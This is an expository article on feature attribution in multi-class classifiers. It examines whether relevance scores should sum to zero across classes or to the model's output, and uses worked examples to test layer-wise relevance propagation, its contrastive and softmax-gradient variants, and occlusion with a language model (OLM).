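# Feature Attribution in Multi-Class Classifiers: Should Scores Sum to Zero Across Classes or to the Model's Output?

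## Relevance scores, class outputs and the two sums

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each feature of an input, such as a word in a sentence, a pixel in a photograph or a measurement in a row of patient data, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

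Much of the theory concerns models with a single output. A multi-class classifier has one output per class, so each feature gets one score per class. For example, the word "dreadful" in a film review may count towards the class "negative" and against the class "positive". Researchers have proposed two rules for the sums of these scores. The class zero-sum rule requires each feature's scores to sum to zero across the classes. Completeness requires the scores for each class to sum, across the features, to the model's output for that class. Whether a method can obey both rules depends on how "the output" is defined.

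### Logits and probabilities

Take a neural network that sorts inputs into three classes, A, B and C. Its last layer computes one real number for each class, the class's logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

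Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ is its probability. Logits of 1.39, 1.10 and 1.10 have exponentials of about 4, 3 and 3, and dividing these by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The probabilities always sum to one, so a class can only gain probability that other classes lose. The logits have no such constraint, so all three can rise at once. If they rise by the same amount, the probabilities do not change.

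An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability of a class. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of one target class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. Here $f_c(x)$ denotes either kind of output for class $c$ on input $x$.

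### A table with two kinds of total

The relevance score $r(i,c)$ is the number that a method gives to feature $i$ for class $c$ on one input. A positive score means that the feature supports the class, a negative score that it detracts from it. With two features and three classes there are six scores, and it helps to lay them out as a table:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
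| Feature 1 | $r(1,A)$ | $r(1,B)$ | $r(1,C)$ | 0 under class zero-sum |
| Feature 2 | $r(2,A)$ | $r(2,B)$ | $r(2,C)$ | 0 under class zero-sum |
| Column total under completeness | set by the output for A | set by the output for B | set by the output for C | |

Class zero-sum constrains the rows. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed it as an axiom:

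$$\sum_{c} r(i,c) = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

They state it for outputs that the model normalises over the classes, as softmax does. They reason that if the total is fixed, a feature that raises the output for one class must lower the outputs for the others by the same total amount, and that a method that gives a feature positive relevance for every class does little to explain the model.

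Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrates the point with two invented explanations of a sentiment classifier. In one of them each word has the same score for positive and for negative sentiment, and a reader cannot tell which class the word helped. In the other the two scores have opposite signs, and the reader can. (With only two classes the rule makes the second column a mirror image of the first, so it adds no new information. With three or more it starts to matter where a feature's support for a class comes from.)

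The columns need more care, because completeness comes in two versions. Under raw completeness, the scores for a class total the output itself:

$$\sum_{i} r(i,c) = f_c(x)$$

Harbecke and Alt give the rule in this form, and credit it to the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output backwards through the network's layers. Under baseline completeness, the scores total a difference:

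$$\sum_{i} r(i,c) = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black picture for an image model. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. One version of the rule in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) instead uses many baseline inputs and subtracts the model's mean prediction over them.

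Baseline completeness has several names. Writers on Shapley values call it efficiency, and *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) also lists "summation-to-delta", the DeepLIFT term, and "local accuracy", the SHAP term. Local accuracy moves the baseline output to the other side of the equation as an offset, but the arithmetic is the same.

Requiring scores to sum to $f(x)$ is different from requiring them to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline, but authors sometimes conflate the two. For example, Sarpong and Commey note that the scores of layer-wise relevance propagation sum to $f(x)$, then group the method with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as satisfying a single axiom in which scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The two sums are equal only if the baseline output $f(x')$ is zero.

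Much of the dispute between completeness and class zero-sum depends on the difference between raw and baseline completeness. Consider a classifier that ignores its input and always returns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for classes A, B and C. No feature affects the output, so every score should be zero, yet raw completeness requires the scores for class A to total 0.4. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that on a constant, non-zero model, no method can satisfy raw completeness and also give zero to features that have no effect. Harbecke similarly objects that completeness forces a method to assign relevance even where the model has found no information for any class. This objection holds for raw completeness but not for baseline completeness, under which the constant classifier's scores total zero for every class.

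Sundararajan and colleagues recommend baselines whose output is close to zero, because the scores can then be read as a division of the output itself. With such a baseline, it would matter little which version is used. A near-zero output is plausible for a single label of an object-recognition network shown a black image, but it is impossible for all three classes of a softmax classifier at once. The baseline probabilities also sum to one, so at least one of them is a third or more.

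*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual reason for wanting the columns to add up, which is that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.2 then represents 0.2 units of the column's total. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, rather than only to pick the top label. Many classifiers are used only to pick the top label, so the argument for completeness is somewhat weaker for them.

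### Why axioms

Both rules are axioms, which researchers stipulate in advance and then check methods against. They use axioms because they have no ground truth to compare an explanation with. If an attribution for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the method may be wrong, or the network may be using the leaf.

Sundararajan and colleagues started the axiomatic practice for deep networks with this problem in mind. They considered the obvious empirical tests and found each of them ambiguous. One can scramble the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the output falls, but it may fall merely because the network has never seen a picture like the scrambled one. One can check whether the scores sit inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings may be legitimate evidence. (Axioms for dividing credit are much older. Shapley's date from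 1953, and Sarpong and Commey describe how Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied his approach to individual classifications before SHAP made it popular.)

Sarpong and Commey also give the current statement of the position. They argue that when two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues as evidence that disagreement is common. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

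Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the standard axioms are often too restrictive. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that authors call a property "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose. They particularly criticize additive rules, which suit linear models but can mislead users about models whose features interact. Neither objection provides a ground truth, so the choice between class zero-sum and completeness has to depend on how each rule affects the scores in particular cases.

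### What it means to remove a feature

Most methods determine a feature's contribution by estimating what the model would have done without it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods based on this idea. They describe each as a combination of how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results as an explanation.

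Most models need a value in every input slot, so a feature cannot simply be left out. One can fill the slot with a default value such as zero, average the model's output over many replacement values from some distribution, or train a separate model for every subset of the features, which takes a lot of computation. The choice affects the scores. Harbecke and Alt give the example of a sentiment model that correctly rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive but treats any ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting any word may then sharply lower the positive output because the sentence is no longer grammatical.

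For a fixed removal method, $v_c(S)$ is the output for class $c$ when only the features in the set $S$ are present. This output is $f_c(x)$ when all features are present and the baseline output when none are.

Occlusion is the simplest way to get scores from these values. It removes one feature, leaves the rest in place, and takes the change in the output as the score. With $N$ for the set of all features:

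$$r_{\text{occ}}(i,c) = v_c(N) - v_c(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For $d$ features this works out as

$$r_{\text{Sh}}(i,c) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_c(S \cup \{i\}) - v_c(S)\bigr]$$

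where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula for feature 1 shrinks to

$$r_{\text{Sh}}(1,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v_c(\{1\}) - v_c(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v_c(\{1,2\}) - v_c(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The two bracketed terms are equal if feature 1 has the same effect whether or not feature 2 is there. Where they differ, the features interact. The interaction is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

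$$I_c = v_c(\{1,2\}) - v_c(\{1\}) - v_c(\{2\}) + v_c(\varnothing)$$

Occlusion gives each feature its separate effect plus the whole interaction $I_c$, so the interaction appears twice in the column. The Shapley value adds only half of $I_c$ to each feature's separate effect.

Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show how much the scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, the interaction is 1, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), feature 2 gets a score of 1 and feature 1 gets 0, because feature 1 already equals its baseline value. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the scores differ because they measure contributions relative to different baselines.

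### A running example

A small made-up classifier is enough to try the two rules on. It has two features, three classes, and the following probabilities:

| Features present | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The input being explained has both features, and the baseline has neither. Feature 1 alone moves 0.1 of probability from class C to class A, and feature 2 alone moves 0.1 from class B to class A. Together they raise the probability of A by 0.4, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction for class A is 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.1 each for classes B and C.

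Class zero-sum requires each feature's three scores to add up to zero. Raw completeness requires column totals of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to one, so no table whose two rows each sum to zero can match them. Baseline completeness requires column totals of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, which add up to zero, so a table can satisfy both baseline completeness and class zero-sum.

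## Layer-wise relevance propagation: scores that add up to the output

Raw completeness, the property that scores add up to the model's output, comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for showing which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output for one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has been divided among the pixels.

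### The redistribution rule

A neuron in a network multiplies the value of each neuron that feeds it by a weight and adds up the products. It then usually applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. If neuron $i$ has the value $a_i$ and its connection to neuron $k$ has the weight $w_{ik}$, it contributes $a_i w_{ik}$ to the sum. LRP's basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of neuron $k$ in proportion to these contributions:

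$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each of them, and its own relevance is the sum of those shares.

Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 2, and the two neurons feeding it contribute 3 and −2. The contributions sum to 1, so the two neurons receive 6 and −4. The second neuron's share is negative because its contribution has the opposite sign from the sum. The shares still total 2, because the fractions in the rule always sum to 1.

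No relevance is therefore lost between one layer and the next. The procedure begins by giving the output neuron its own value as relevance, so the same total carries through to the input:

$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i r(i,c)$$

Equating the two ends of this chain gives raw completeness. Bach and colleagues treat conservation as the defining constraint of LRP and allow any redistribution formula that satisfies it. They also warn that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores have the correct total, but they all have the same sign as the output, so they can never show evidence both for and against the prediction.

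The basic rule can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 2 is split into 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The first moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant. Adding 0.1 here gives 30 and −29, which total only 1, so half the relevance is lost and raw completeness fails. The second redistributes relevance over positive and negative contributions separately, with fixed weights that sum to one. If the positive contributions get all the weight, the first neuron receives 2 and the second receives nothing. This positive-only version is common in work on image networks.

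### Which output the scores add up to

Bach and colleagues assume a classifier whose output is a real number with a threshold at zero. A positive output means that the object is present, a negative output means that it is absent, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. If a classifier returns a probability, they recommend subtracting 0.5 first. In their experiments on handwritten digits, which have ten classes, they start from the last linear layer and leave out the softmax, so the scores add up to an $f(x)$ that is a logit rather than a normalised probability. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* also starts LRP below the softmax.

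Raw completeness always conflicts with class zero-sum when applied to probabilities. Subtracting 0.5 from each probability removes the conflict for two classes, since 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.3 and −0.3, but not for three, where the shifted outputs sum to −0.5. For logits, raw completeness makes all the scores in the table add up to the sum of the logits, so both rules can hold only on inputs where that sum is zero.

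Harbecke and Alt state their axiom only for normalised outputs, so it does not strictly cover LRP on logits. Their criticism that completeness assigns undue relevance still applies to LRP, and a single linear layer can illustrate what they might mean.

### A linear layer with three classes

Take a layer with two features, three classes and no bias terms. Both features have the value 1. The weights are 2 and 1 for class A, 1 and 1 for class B, and 1 and 0 for class C, which gives logits of 3, 2 and 1. In a linear layer the basic rule simply returns each feature's weight times its value:

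| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Column total (logit) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Feature 1 has a positive score for every class. Its score of 1 for class C correctly measures its effect on the logit, which falls from 1 to 0 if feature 1 is set to zero, but is a poor guide to its effect on the probability of C. With both features present, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without feature 1, the logits are 1, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Feature 1 therefore makes both B and C less likely, despite its positive scores for them.

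A reader can see by comparing the table's columns that feature 1 adds one more unit to A than to B or C, so it favours A over both and does not separate B from C. The column for C alone is not enough to work this out.

The size of the scores is also partly arbitrary. Add 10 to feature 1's weight for every class, and its scores become 12, 11 and 11, while the probabilities stay the same for every possible input. Two networks that always agree on the probabilities can therefore have very different LRP scores. (Subtracting each feature's mean score across the classes would remove the common part.)

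Switching to baseline completeness does not make the rows sum to zero here. If the baseline sets both features to zero, all three baseline logits are zero, so the column totals must still be 3, 2 and 1. The rows fail to sum to zero under either version of completeness because the logits can all rise together.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as redistributing each class's score separately, and on that reading a feature can support several classes. For example, in the handwritten digits used by Bach and colleagues, the middle stroke of a 3 counts towards both "3" and "8", because both digits have one. The two digits differ on the left side, where the missing connections count for "3" and against "8". When the researchers flipped the highest-scoring blank pixels of 3s, the network began to classify the images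 as 8s. The middle stroke's score correctly shows that this part of the image resembles an 8, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose 3 over 8.

### Where the bias goes

Most networks add a bias to each neuron's sum, a constant that does not depend on the input. Suppose that class A in the example has a bias of 1. Its logit is now 4, but the features contribute only 3 of it. LRP has to do something with the remaining unit, and researchers have used several options:

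| Treatment of the bias | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share it equally among the features | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Share it in proportion to the contributions | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Let the bias keep its part | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For linear models, Bach and colleagues share the bias equally among the features. For neural networks, they let the bias absorb some of the relevance and mention that one can redistribute it if necessary. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, bypass the biases and divide the relevance according to the contributions alone, as in the middle row. Sharing the bias preserves raw completeness but credits features with something they did not cause. If the bias keeps its share, each feature gets its actual contribution, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

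No cleverer way of sharing can avoid this choice, because of the impossibility result for constant models by Taimeskhanov and Garreau. Their proof, in an appendix, covers any attribution method and needs three assumptions:

- The models to be explained include at least one constant function with a non-zero value.
- If changing feature $j$ never changes the model's output, on any input and for any replacement value, then feature $j$ has a score of zero on every input. They call this Sensitivity.
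- Raw completeness holds for every model and every input.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a number $c$ other than zero and a model that returns $c$ for every input.
2. No change to any feature affects this output, so by Sensitivity every score is zero, and so is their sum.
3. By raw completeness, the sum of the scores is also $c$.
4. Then $c = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $c$.

The proof does not require the method to be linear or continuous. It involves only one output, so it is an objection to raw completeness even for someone who doesn't care whether scores sum to zero across classes. A constant model is a network with nothing but a bias. Sharing that bias equally among the inputs would violate Sensitivity, and assigning none of it to the inputs would violate raw completeness. Restricting the models to ReLU networks without biases also avoids the objection. Such a network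 returns zero when all its inputs are zero, so the only constant function it can represent is zero, and step 1 of the proof fails.

Adding a baseline also removes the contradiction, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that a conflict remains if Sensitivity is defined locally, so that a feature gets zero when changing it makes no difference near the input. Consider a two-feature model that returns 1 when feature 1 is at least zero and 0 otherwise, with a baseline where feature 1 is negative. At an input where feature 1 is far above zero, no small change to either feature affects the output, so both scores should be zero, but baseline completeness requires them to sum to 1. Scores that add up to a difference from a baseline reflect the whole distance to that baseline, so a feature can get a large score without having any effect close to the input.

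### Contrastive LRP

The overlap between classes can be much worse in deep image networks than in the linear layer. Gu and colleagues applied LRP to three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the positive-only rule in every layer except the first. The maps for an image's top three classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals regardless of which one was being explained.

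Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which determine where relevance can flow regardless of the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) give a more specific reason in *When Explanations Lie*. Under the positive-only rule, the backward pass multiplies together one matrix per layer, none of which has negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The choice of class can then change only the map's scale or overall sign. In networks made of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers, the basic rule equals the gradient times the input, which does not collapse in this way.

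Conservation therefore neither causes nor prevents the identical maps. If each pixel's share of the logit were the same for every class, each column would still add up to its logit exactly, but the table would contain no information about what separates the classes.

Gu and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a second map. The first map starts from the target class's logit $z_t$, as in ordinary LRP. For the second, they spread the same amount evenly over all the other classes and propagate it from there. They subtract the second map from the first and replace negative results with zero. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write this as a single backward pass with the following starting values, where $N$ is the number of classes:

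$$R_n = \begin{cases} z_t & n = t \\[2pt] -\dfrac{z_t}{N-1} & n \neq t \end{cases}$$

This matches the original description. (Gu and colleagues also have a second version, which builds the map to be subtracted by negating the weights into the target neuron.)

The starting values sum to zero, so if the rule conserves relevance, the pixel scores in one explanation also sum to zero before clipping. Raw completeness therefore fails, because the column for class A totals 0 instead of the logit. Summing to zero within one explanation is easy to confuse with class zero-sum, in which one feature's scores sum to zero across the explanations of all the classes.

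The bias-free linear layer can serve as a test. To explain class A, the method starts with 3 for A and −1.5 each for B and C. Feature 1 supplies two thirds of A's logit, half of B's and all of C's, so its score is 2 − 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.25. Repeating this for the other classes gives:

| Contrastive LRP, before clipping | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.25 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −0.50 |
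| Feature 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.42 | 0.50 |
| Column total | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The columns cancel and the rows do not. The reason is visible in the starting values. Summed over the explanations of all $N$ classes, the starting value at class $n$ comes to

$$z_n - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t \neq n} z_t = \frac{N}{N-1}\,(z_n - \bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. This is zero for every class only when all the logits are equal, in which case the network has no preference to explain. Clipping makes cancellation even less likely. Once every score is zero or positive, a feature's scores can sum to zero only if all of them are zero.

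The signs are also wrong. Feature 1 raises the probability of A from 0.42 to 0.67, more than feature 2 does, yet contrastive LRP gives it a negative score for A, which clipping then sets to zero. The even penalty causes this. Class C has a logit of only 1 but receives a penalty of 1.5, all of which goes to feature 1.

### Softmax-gradient LRP

Iwana and colleagues object to the even penalty on similar grounds. They construct a small network in which penalties from two other classes wipe out the relevance of the neuron that matters most for the target. Their alternative, softmax-gradient LRP, penalises each class according to its probability. The starting values are the derivatives of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to the logits:

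$$R_n = \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = \begin{cases} p_t(1 - p_t) & n = t \\ -p_t\, p_n & n \neq t \end{cases}$$

These also sum to zero within one explanation, because the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_t$. Iwana and colleagues mention this balance as an advantage that their method shares with contrastive LRP. The values have a further property that contrastive LRP lacks. Hold the class $n$ fixed and add up its starting values over the explanations of all the targets:

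$$\sum_t \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_n} = \frac{\partial}{\partial z_n} \sum_t p_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial z_n}\, 1 = 0$$

The propagation rule is linear in the starting values, since the shares depend only on the weights and the neurons' values and are the same for every target. If the starting values cancel across targets, so do every feature's scores. Before clipping, then, softmax-gradient LRP satisfies class zero-sum on every input. On the linear layer it gives:

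| Softmax-gradient LRP, before clipping | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.007 | −0.038 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.007 | 0.038 | −0.031 | 0 |
| Column total | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Like contrastive LRP, the published method clips negative scores to zero, so it loses the property again. After clipping, feature 1 has scores of 0.007, 0 and 0.031, and a reader would conclude that it mainly supports class C.

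That conclusion would be false. Feature 1 lowers the probability of C from 0.16 to 0.09, but its score for C is positive even in the unclipped table. The sign is wrong because LRP's rule is designed to divide up a quantity, while the starting values here are slopes. Feature 1 supplies all of C's logit, so it receives all of C's positive starting value, but it shares the negative ones for A and B with feature 2. If we multiply each starting value by its logit before propagating, feature 1's scores become 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06. These scores also sum to zero, but their signs agree with the effect measured by removing feature 1, so a method can satisfy class zero-sum whether or not it gets the direction of an effect right.

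Both variants were designed for photographs, where they improve on plain LRP, so a single layer with two features is a harsh test of them. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Gu and colleagues replaced a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-scoring point with average values and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. On the older network AlexNet, the average drop was 0.16 for LRP and 0.21 for contrastive LRP, compared with 0.08 for a random patch. On the deeper VGG16, the advantage of contrastive LRP almost disappeared, with a drop of 0.38 compared with 0.37 for LRP. Guided backpropagation did better than both, at 0.45.

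Iwana and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG16. Masking the patch that softmax-gradient LRP rated most relevant reduced the correct class's probability more than masking the patch chosen by LRP or contrastive LRP, for every patch size they tried. Softmax-gradient LRP also did best when they targeted the second most probable class, which often belongs to another object in the picture. When they masked the patch that plain LRP rated most relevant to the second class, that class's probability went up. The patch was presumably evidence for the first class, so this is the same error that plain LRP produces with feature 1 and class C, now on photographs. Both variants still do badly when the target object fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it.

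These tests check only where the highest positive score falls, so they provide little evidence about the negative scores. Both methods discard the negative scores, and without them a feature's scores can't cancel across classes.

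## Occlusion with a language model: the class zero-sum axiom and its conflict with completeness

Harbecke and Alt proposed class zero-sum together with their method OLM, which explains text classifiers by combining occlusion with language modelling. To score a word, OLM replaces it with others that a language model predicts are likely in the same place, and measures how much the probability of a class changes. Unlike the two LRP variants, OLM keeps its negative scores.

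### How OLM scores a word

Deleting a word, or putting a placeholder for an unknown word in its slot, can leave an ungrammatical sentence. To avoid this, OLM hides the word from a language model and samples replacements from the model's predictions. Harbecke and Alt used BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks in text, and drew 100 replacements per word. The classifier rates each altered sentence, and OLM subtracts the average rating from the rating of the original:

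$$r(i,c) = f_c(x) - \sum_{w} p_{LM}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, $p_{LM}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the language model's probability for word $w$ in the gap, and $f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w)$ is the probability of class $c$ when $w$ fills the gap.

Harbecke works through the sentence "good film, but very glum." The classifier gives it a 0.98 probability of being positive. BERT samples "bad" as a replacement for "glum" in 26 of the 100 draws, and this replacement lowers the probability to 0.003. Those 26 draws add about 0.25 to the score of "glum" for the positive class. Other common replacements, such as "short" and "old", leave the prediction almost unchanged. The total is positive, so according to OLM "glum" supports a positive rating.

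This sounds wrong, but it happens because OLM compares "glum" with the words that would probably have appeared in its place, rather than with an empty slot or a neutral word. After "good film, but very", many of those words would have made the sentence more negative than "glum" does.

### Why each word's scores cancel

A softmax classifier's probabilities total one for the original sentence and for every altered sentence. Harbecke and Alt's proof that OLM satisfies class zero-sum only needs this fact. Take one word and add up its scores over all the classes:

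$$\sum_c r(i,c) = \sum_c f_c(x) - \sum_{w} p_{LM}(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) \sum_c f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w) = 1 - \sum_{w} p_{LM}(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) = 0$$

The last step holds because the language model's probabilities also total one. The proof doesn't require the replacements to be good. Deleting the word also satisfies class zero-sum, as does any method that subtracts one set of class probabilities from another.

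Whether the scores cancel across classes does depend on their scale, however. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposes almost the same method as OLM, but measures the change in log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the change in probability. With two classes the scores still cancel, because the odds of one class are the inverse of the odds of the other, but with three they generally don't. In the made-up classifier with two features and three classes, removing feature 1 changes the probabilities from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The log-odds scores for feature 1 are 2, −1.17 and −1.95, which total −1.12.

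These log-odds scores violate the axiom but still have the right signs. The log-odds of a class rise exactly when its probability rises, and the probabilities can't all rise at once, so a feature can never get a positive score for every class.

### The case for the axiom

That example weakens one of the arguments for class zero-sum. Harbecke and Alt object to methods that give a feature positive relevance for every class. Harbecke adds that the axiom justifies reading a positive score as support for a class and a negative score as the opposite, which readers may take for granted. But ruling out features that support every class only requires that at least one of each feature's scores not be positive, which is a weaker condition than requiring the scores to sum to zero.

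Exact cancellation also lets us read the scores as shifts in probability between classes. Removing feature 1 in the same example gives probability scores of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for classes A, B and C. The feature raises the probability of A by 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from B and 0.2 from C. We can't account for the gain this way on the log-odds scale.

Someone who only wants to know why the classifier preferred A to B can subtract a feature's score for B from its score for A. This does not require cancellation, because adding the same amount to all of that feature's scores would not change the difference. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, suggests this subtraction for Shapley values. For a related purpose, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier DeepLIFT paper, subtracted the mean weight across the classes so that an input that contributes equally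 to all of them scores zero.

Harbecke's other main argument is that completeness forces a method to assign "undue relevance". Suppose a sentiment classifier returns 0.5 for both "positive" and "negative" on the sentence "The film runs for two hours", and replacing any word leaves these outputs unchanged. OLM gives every word a score of zero. Raw completeness requires the words' scores to total 0.5 for each class, so the words must on balance support both classes, although nothing in the sentence moved the classifier toward either.

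This is a strong objection if a score is supposed to represent evidence. A defender of raw completeness could reply that the scores only divide up the output, but then a positive score would no longer be a reason to think the word mattered. The objection also depends on the scale of the output. On the zero-centred outputs for which Bach and colleagues designed LRP, an uninformative sentence would have an output of zero, so its scores would sum to zero.

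A method can satisfy class zero-sum and still assign undue relevance. In the same sentence, it could give "two" a score of 0.4 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative", which sum to zero. A method could also satisfy the axiom by giving every feature a score of zero, regardless of the input or classifier. OLM avoids undue relevance because it measures changes in the output, which is also why its scores cancel.

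Harbecke and Alt also cite Gosiewska and Biecek, who argue that scores forced to add up to the prediction misrepresent features that interact. This argument counts against completeness but doesn't support class zero-sum. OLM replaces one word at a time, and Harbecke admits that it can't properly evaluate a structure like "good … but … glum", where two of the words may already determine the effect of the third.

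### The proof of conflict

Harbecke and Alt prove that the two rules conflict by assuming that a method satisfies both and summing its whole table of scores in two ways. Let $d$ be the number of features and $C$ the set of classes.

1. By class zero-sum, each feature's scores total zero, so the whole table does too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sum_{c \in C} r(i,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} 0 = 0$$

2. By raw completeness, the scores for each class total its probability, and the probabilities total one:

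$$\sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i=1}^{d} r(i,c) = \sum_{c \in C} f_c(x) = 1$$

3. The order of addition makes no difference to a finite sum, so 0 = 1, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct and applies to every input of every softmax classifier, even if the classifier is linear and its features don't interact. However, step 2 uses raw completeness, and the paper concludes that class zero-sum and completeness "rule each other out" without considering the version of completeness with a baseline.

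To see how far the conflict extends, replace the probabilities with any other quantity that someone might want to explain. Let $g_c$ be the required total for class $c$. If both rules hold, adding up the table in the same two ways gives

$$\sum_{c \in C} g_c = 0$$

This condition is also sufficient for a suitable table to exist. If the totals $g_c$ sum to zero, give every feature the score $g_c/d$ for class $c$. Each column then adds up to $g_c$, and each row adds up to $\frac{1}{d}\sum_c g_c = 0$. These scores would be a useless explanation, since every feature gets the same ones, but they prove that the two rules are compatible. Whether they conflict therefore depends entirely on the choice of $g_c$:

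| Required total for each class | Sum over the classes | Can both rules hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Never |
| Probability minus baseline probability | 0 | Always |
| Logit | Sum of the logits | Only if that sum is zero |
| Logit minus baseline logit | Change in the sum of the logits | Only if that sum has not changed |
| Centred logit (the logit minus the mean logit over all classes) | 0 | Always |

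The proof thus shows that the class zero-sum axiom conflicts with raw completeness on probabilities, but not with baseline completeness. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can satisfy both the axiom and baseline completeness when they explain class probabilities relative to a baseline. This limits the importance of the result, because much of the literature already uses a baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) measures attributions from a reference output, such as the model's average output or its output for an empty string. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) likewise starts from a base distribution over the classes.

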